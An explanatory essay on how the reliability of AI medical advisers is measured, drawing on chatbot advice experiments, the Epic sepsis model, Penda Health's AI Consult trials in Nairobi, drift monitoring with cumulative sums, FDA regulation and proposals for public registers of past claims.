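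Agreement misleads people when they and the adviser share a bias. Suppose a user gets 70 of 100 questions right. An independent adviser that gets 80 right will agree with the user on 62. Another adviser has learned from the same misleading articles as the user and makes the same 30 mistakes. It agrees on all 100, so a user who judges by agreement will prefer it, although it is less accurate and can never correct them. If both believe that a heart attack always causes chest pain, the adviser will confirm the user's decision to ignore a pain in the jaw.

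An adviser that repeats the user's opinion has the same effect. Jaquiery and Yeung built one that agreed with participants on the dots 80% of the time and was right 62.6% of the time, and another that agreed 62.6% of the time and was right 80% of the time. Advice from the more accurate adviser raised participants' accuracy by about five points, while advice from the more agreeable one lowered it by about one. Asking a second chatbot only partly solves this, because related chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, as they did on the psychiatric emergencies.

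### Low stakes, short sessions and old models

None of these participants had anything serious to lose. Bean and colleagues paid each person £2.25, and the students who talked to GPT-4.5 took part through their university's psychology department. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or be too frightened to describe it well. They could also answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when they press on it. The experiments can't show whether real patients would do better or worse.

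The sessions were also short. In the first experiment with GPT-4.5, conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average, and each student had five. A regular user may have hundreds of conversations over a year and learn the outcome of only a few. Feedback in ordinary life is slower and less clear than a message giving the right answer. These experiments can't show how trust develops over months, or whether one serious error would end it.

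The models in these experiments date fastest. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* appeared online on 9 February 2026, almost 16 months later. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by the time the study of students came out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether the people using them will also do better. A model that asks better questions could recover the facts that users leave out, but users would still have to recognise the right suggestion. Jaquiery and Yeung's results should last longer, because their advisers were simple programs and the experiments measured only how people chose between them.

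## Observation of systems in use

Hospitals and clinics have used AI advisers on real patients for years, so their records can cover more cases, over longer periods, than an experiment with volunteers. Some of the largest sets of records concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

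### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's own tests and outside tests produced different estimates of its accuracy, and several outside teams found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from other patients.

Andrew Wong and other researchers published the best-known outside test of the Epic sepsis model in 2021. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) reports that in this test, at the standard threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients. Its alerts were right 12% of the time, so doctors got about seven false alarms for each true one. In a hospital where 6% of patients develop sepsis, those rates would mean an alert for about one patient in six.

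*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests some reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Epic had also compared the scores with nonclinical records of who had sepsis.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first. Epic reported discrimination of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues checked this on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

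| Health system | Discrimination | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The results confirm Epic's figures and are a clear improvement on the first version, whose discrimination on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score means different things in different hospitals. A score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two, so a hospital that copied another's threshold might miss far more cases than it expected. MetroHealth had the best discrimination, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients.

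The last column shows patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores that early, so the researchers excluded these patients. If they count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for days has hundreds of chances to cross the threshold. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found discrimination of 0.86 when each hospital stay counted as one prediction, but 0.62 when each score did. Counting each score, there were about 24 false alerts for each true one. The per-stay figure is relevant to a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, and the per-score figure to a nurse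 who has to answer every alert.

The alerts may also have influenced the data used to judge them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert can prompt them to do. Doctors saw the new version's alerts, while the old version ran silently, so this bias would favour the new one. The bias was probably small, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

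### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has studied how AI advice affects clinicians and patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a comment that the clinician may open. A red pop-up requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

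Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the system in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. (The abstract gives a total of 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which visits had involved AI, looked for errors in the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. These are the results from 1 March onwards, after a month of familiarisation:

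| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI | 95% interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

By these figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. However, the physicians judged the visits from written records alone. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes than those without it, about 600 characters compared with 490, so part of the improvement may be better note-taking. Two physicians who rated the same visit also often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but random disagreement would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

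Patients did not clearly benefit from the AI. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those whose clinician prescribed inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

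### How Penda revised the system

Penda's first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version ran automatically, but at first clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as colleagues for whom the system ran in the background without showing its warnings.

Staff watched clinicians at work and found that the system responded slowly when many people used it at once. It also recommended tests that the clinics didn't offer. Penda reduced the average response time to under three seconds and revised the model's instructions. It then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked. By the end, clinicians with access left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits,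 compared with 40% in the other group.

Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with AI Consult in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% lower afterwards. The later figure reflects the software and the coaching together, so a clinic that installed the software alone might get results closer to the first month's. Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

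OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, chose the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The physicians did not know which visits had involved AI, so they could not favour the product, but both organisations still had an interest in a good result.

### The later randomised trial

A trial with different funding soon followed at the same clinics. The Gates Foundation paid for it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and most of the researchers came from outside Penda. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Experts then judged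 whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference because the two groups' patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers estimate an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

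As in the earlier study, records from the AI group were better. The odds that an expert would find the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high. One reason for the small effect on patients may be that many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does. Another is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 91.8% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored the rest. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial used no extra incentives to act on the warnings.

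The trial provides only limited evidence about rare harms. Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to AI Consult. By the rule of three, finding no such event among 4,693 patients is compatible with a rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean about 250 patients harmed annually. Agweyu and colleagues say that more than 100,000 patients might be needed to detect a modest effect on events this rare.

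### Drift

Even a perfect trial measures performance only during the period in which it runs. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure as causes of drift.

AI Consult seems to have changed how clinicians practise. During the first study, the share of visits in which the first check of the notes produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. It stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. A change in the patients or the model should have affected both groups' rates, so clinicians who saw the warnings probably learned to avoid the mistakes that caused them.

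A change like this can make an adviser's warnings less accurate even if the software stays the same. Suppose clinicians make a serious mistake in 40 of 100 visits, and the system gives a warning in 80% of those visits and 20% of the others. It gives 32 correct warnings and 12 false ones, so 73% are correct. If clinicians improve and make a serious mistake in only 25 visits, it gives 20 correct warnings and 15 false ones, so only 57% are correct. Someone who tracked only that percentage would think the system was failing, although patients were getting better care. But if the system still gave each warning 73% confidence, it would now be overconfident by 16 points, and clinicians might start to ignore it.

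### How a monitor raises an alarm

A monitor can detect such changes while a system is in use. It needs four steps:

1. Log each piece of advice with its date, stated confidence and model version, and record whether the user saw it.
2. Link the advice to the outcome after a fixed waiting time, and count the cases with no known outcome.
3. Compare stated confidence with accuracy, and count missed emergencies separately from ordinary errors.
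4. Raise an alarm when errors become more frequent than chance would explain.

The fourth step is harder than it looks. A hospital that runs an ordinary significance test every week will eventually get an alarm by chance, even if nothing has changed. A **cumulative sum** is designed for repeated checking. It keeps a running score that rises after an error and falls after a right answer, but never goes below zero:

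New score = max(0, old score + points for the latest case)

Suppose a chatbot normally misses 10% of emergencies, and its developer wants to know if the rate doubles to 20%. Each result is scored by the logarithm of how much more likely it is at the higher rate. A miss is twice as likely, so it scores ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69. A correct answer is slightly less likely, so it scores ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. The ratio is close to six to one, so a simple version adds 6 points for each miss and subtracts 1 for each correct answer. Correct answers soon cancel out an occasional miss, but a cluster of misses pushes the score up.

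The developer then chooses the score that triggers an alarm. The table gives the average number of emergencies before an alarm when the score starts at zero.

| Alarm score | Until a false alarm, if the miss rate stays at 10% | Until a true alarm, if it rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 14 |
| 20 | 247 | 37 |
| 30 | 923 | 61 |

Raising the alarm score from 10 to 30 makes false alarms about 21 times rarer, but a true alarm takes about four times as long to sound. With a score of 20, the chatbot would miss about seven emergencies before the alarm, compared with about four at its old rate. If investigating a false alarm takes a day's work, a developer might accept a false alarm every 44 emergencies to avoid those extra misses. If every alarm means shutting down the service, a higher score may be better.

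Emergencies are rare, so observing even 37 could take tens of thousands of messages. Monitoring ordinary errors would provide data much faster, but it might miss a problem that occurs only in emergencies.

The same method can monitor calibration if the points depend on stated confidence. If the alarm is meant to detect a doubling of the odds of error at every level of confidence, an error at 95% confidence adds 0.64 to the score and an error at 60% adds only 0.36, because a calibrated adviser makes more errors at 60%. The score should restart from zero after the developer installs a new model, since the old errors came from a different system. A new model still needs tests on stored cases before release, because a monitor finds regressions only after users have encountered them.

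### What American regulators require

A company that changes a medical device after FDA approval generally has to submit the change for review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, changes that follow a plan the FDA has already authorised are exempt, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Such a plan includes performance requirements. It could, for example, let a company retrain a sepsis model every year if each new version passes a specified test. In August 2025 the FDA published final, non-binding guidance on what these plans should contain.

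Rules for monitoring are less developed. In a request for comment, the FDA noted that many AI devices are tested mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. It asked companies and hospitals what they measure, where they get their data, and what triggers a closer investigation. The FDA said the request proposed no new policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025. Draft guidance from January 2025 also covers monitoring after release. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to finalise it, and the FDA placed it on the B-list of its planned publications.

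Some AI advisers fall outside these rules because the law does not count them as medical devices. The FDA updated its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains that decision-support software must meet several criteria to qualify, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. Monitoring of exempt advisers depends largely on the developer and the customer.

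### What incident reports add and omit

Incident reports can help explain why a failure happened, while statistics only record how often failures occur. Any member of Penda's staff can file one, and they filed 12 during the first study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Two of the patients died. One was a baby with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red warnings recommending oxygen, so the case would have counted as a success in a test of the model's answers. But red warnings did not always appear on screen early in the rollout, and Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

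The other patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The clinician had no access to AI Consult, so did not see the red warnings the system had produced about the heart and lungs. The reports also describe three cases in which clinicians used AI Consult but it failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of them, a patient in early pregnancy received an unsuitable drug.

But the reports can't show how often such failures happen. The physicians on the panel found a treatment error in about half of the visits they rated, while staff filed only 12 reports in nearly 40,000 visits. Many of those errors probably did no noticeable harm, and staff can report only what they notice. If a patient gets worse and goes to another hospital, staff may never file a report. The difference between seven reports and five is also far too small to suggest that AI Consult made care more dangerous.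 A rise in reports may even be a good sign if staff have become more willing to file them.

### Public registers of past claims

Epic's customers and Penda hold the data needed to check an adviser's record, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice do not. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes a public tool that would show how reliable a person's or organisation's past statements have been on each topic. Software would collect the statements, date them, and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the claims against primary sources and the predictions against what happened. Users could see the overall ratings and the individual judgements behind them.

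Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Forethought estimates that a useful record would include between hundreds and tens of thousands of claims. It estimates that assessing the record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, which is cheap if many readers use the result. A few hundred claims would expose a very unreliable source but might be too few to tell two good forecasters apart.

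Disputed outcomes are harder to deal with. Forethought suggests letting users choose which sources to trust, marking some topics as controversial, and scoring a vague claim by averaging over its plausible meanings. These solutions reduce arguments about the method, but two users with different trusted sources could see different ratings for the same person. The language model that checks claims can also be wrong. Random errors make good and bad sources look more alike. If the model makes the same mistake as an adviser, it will mark the adviser's error as correct.

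People can also manipulate their records by deleting failed predictions or making only safe ones. Forethought proposes tracking deletions and measuring how interesting someone's claims are as well as how accurate they are. It expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings, set up rival tools or sue, and recommends publishing the full method so that anyone can check it.

Forethought designed this tool for public statements, and for AI systems it proposes separate tests of qualities such as calibration. A register for AI advisers would be harder to compile because they give most of their advice in private conversations, which outsiders can't collect. A developer who chose which conversations to publish could leave out the failures. An independent organisation could instead test every adviser as forecasting tournaments do, with questions like those that users ask. This would make advisers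 easy to compare, but the results would depend on the questions the organisation chose. Alternatively, the developer could let an auditor draw a random sample of real conversations and follow up the users who agree to it. This would cover what people actually ask, but the users who agree may differ from those who refuse.
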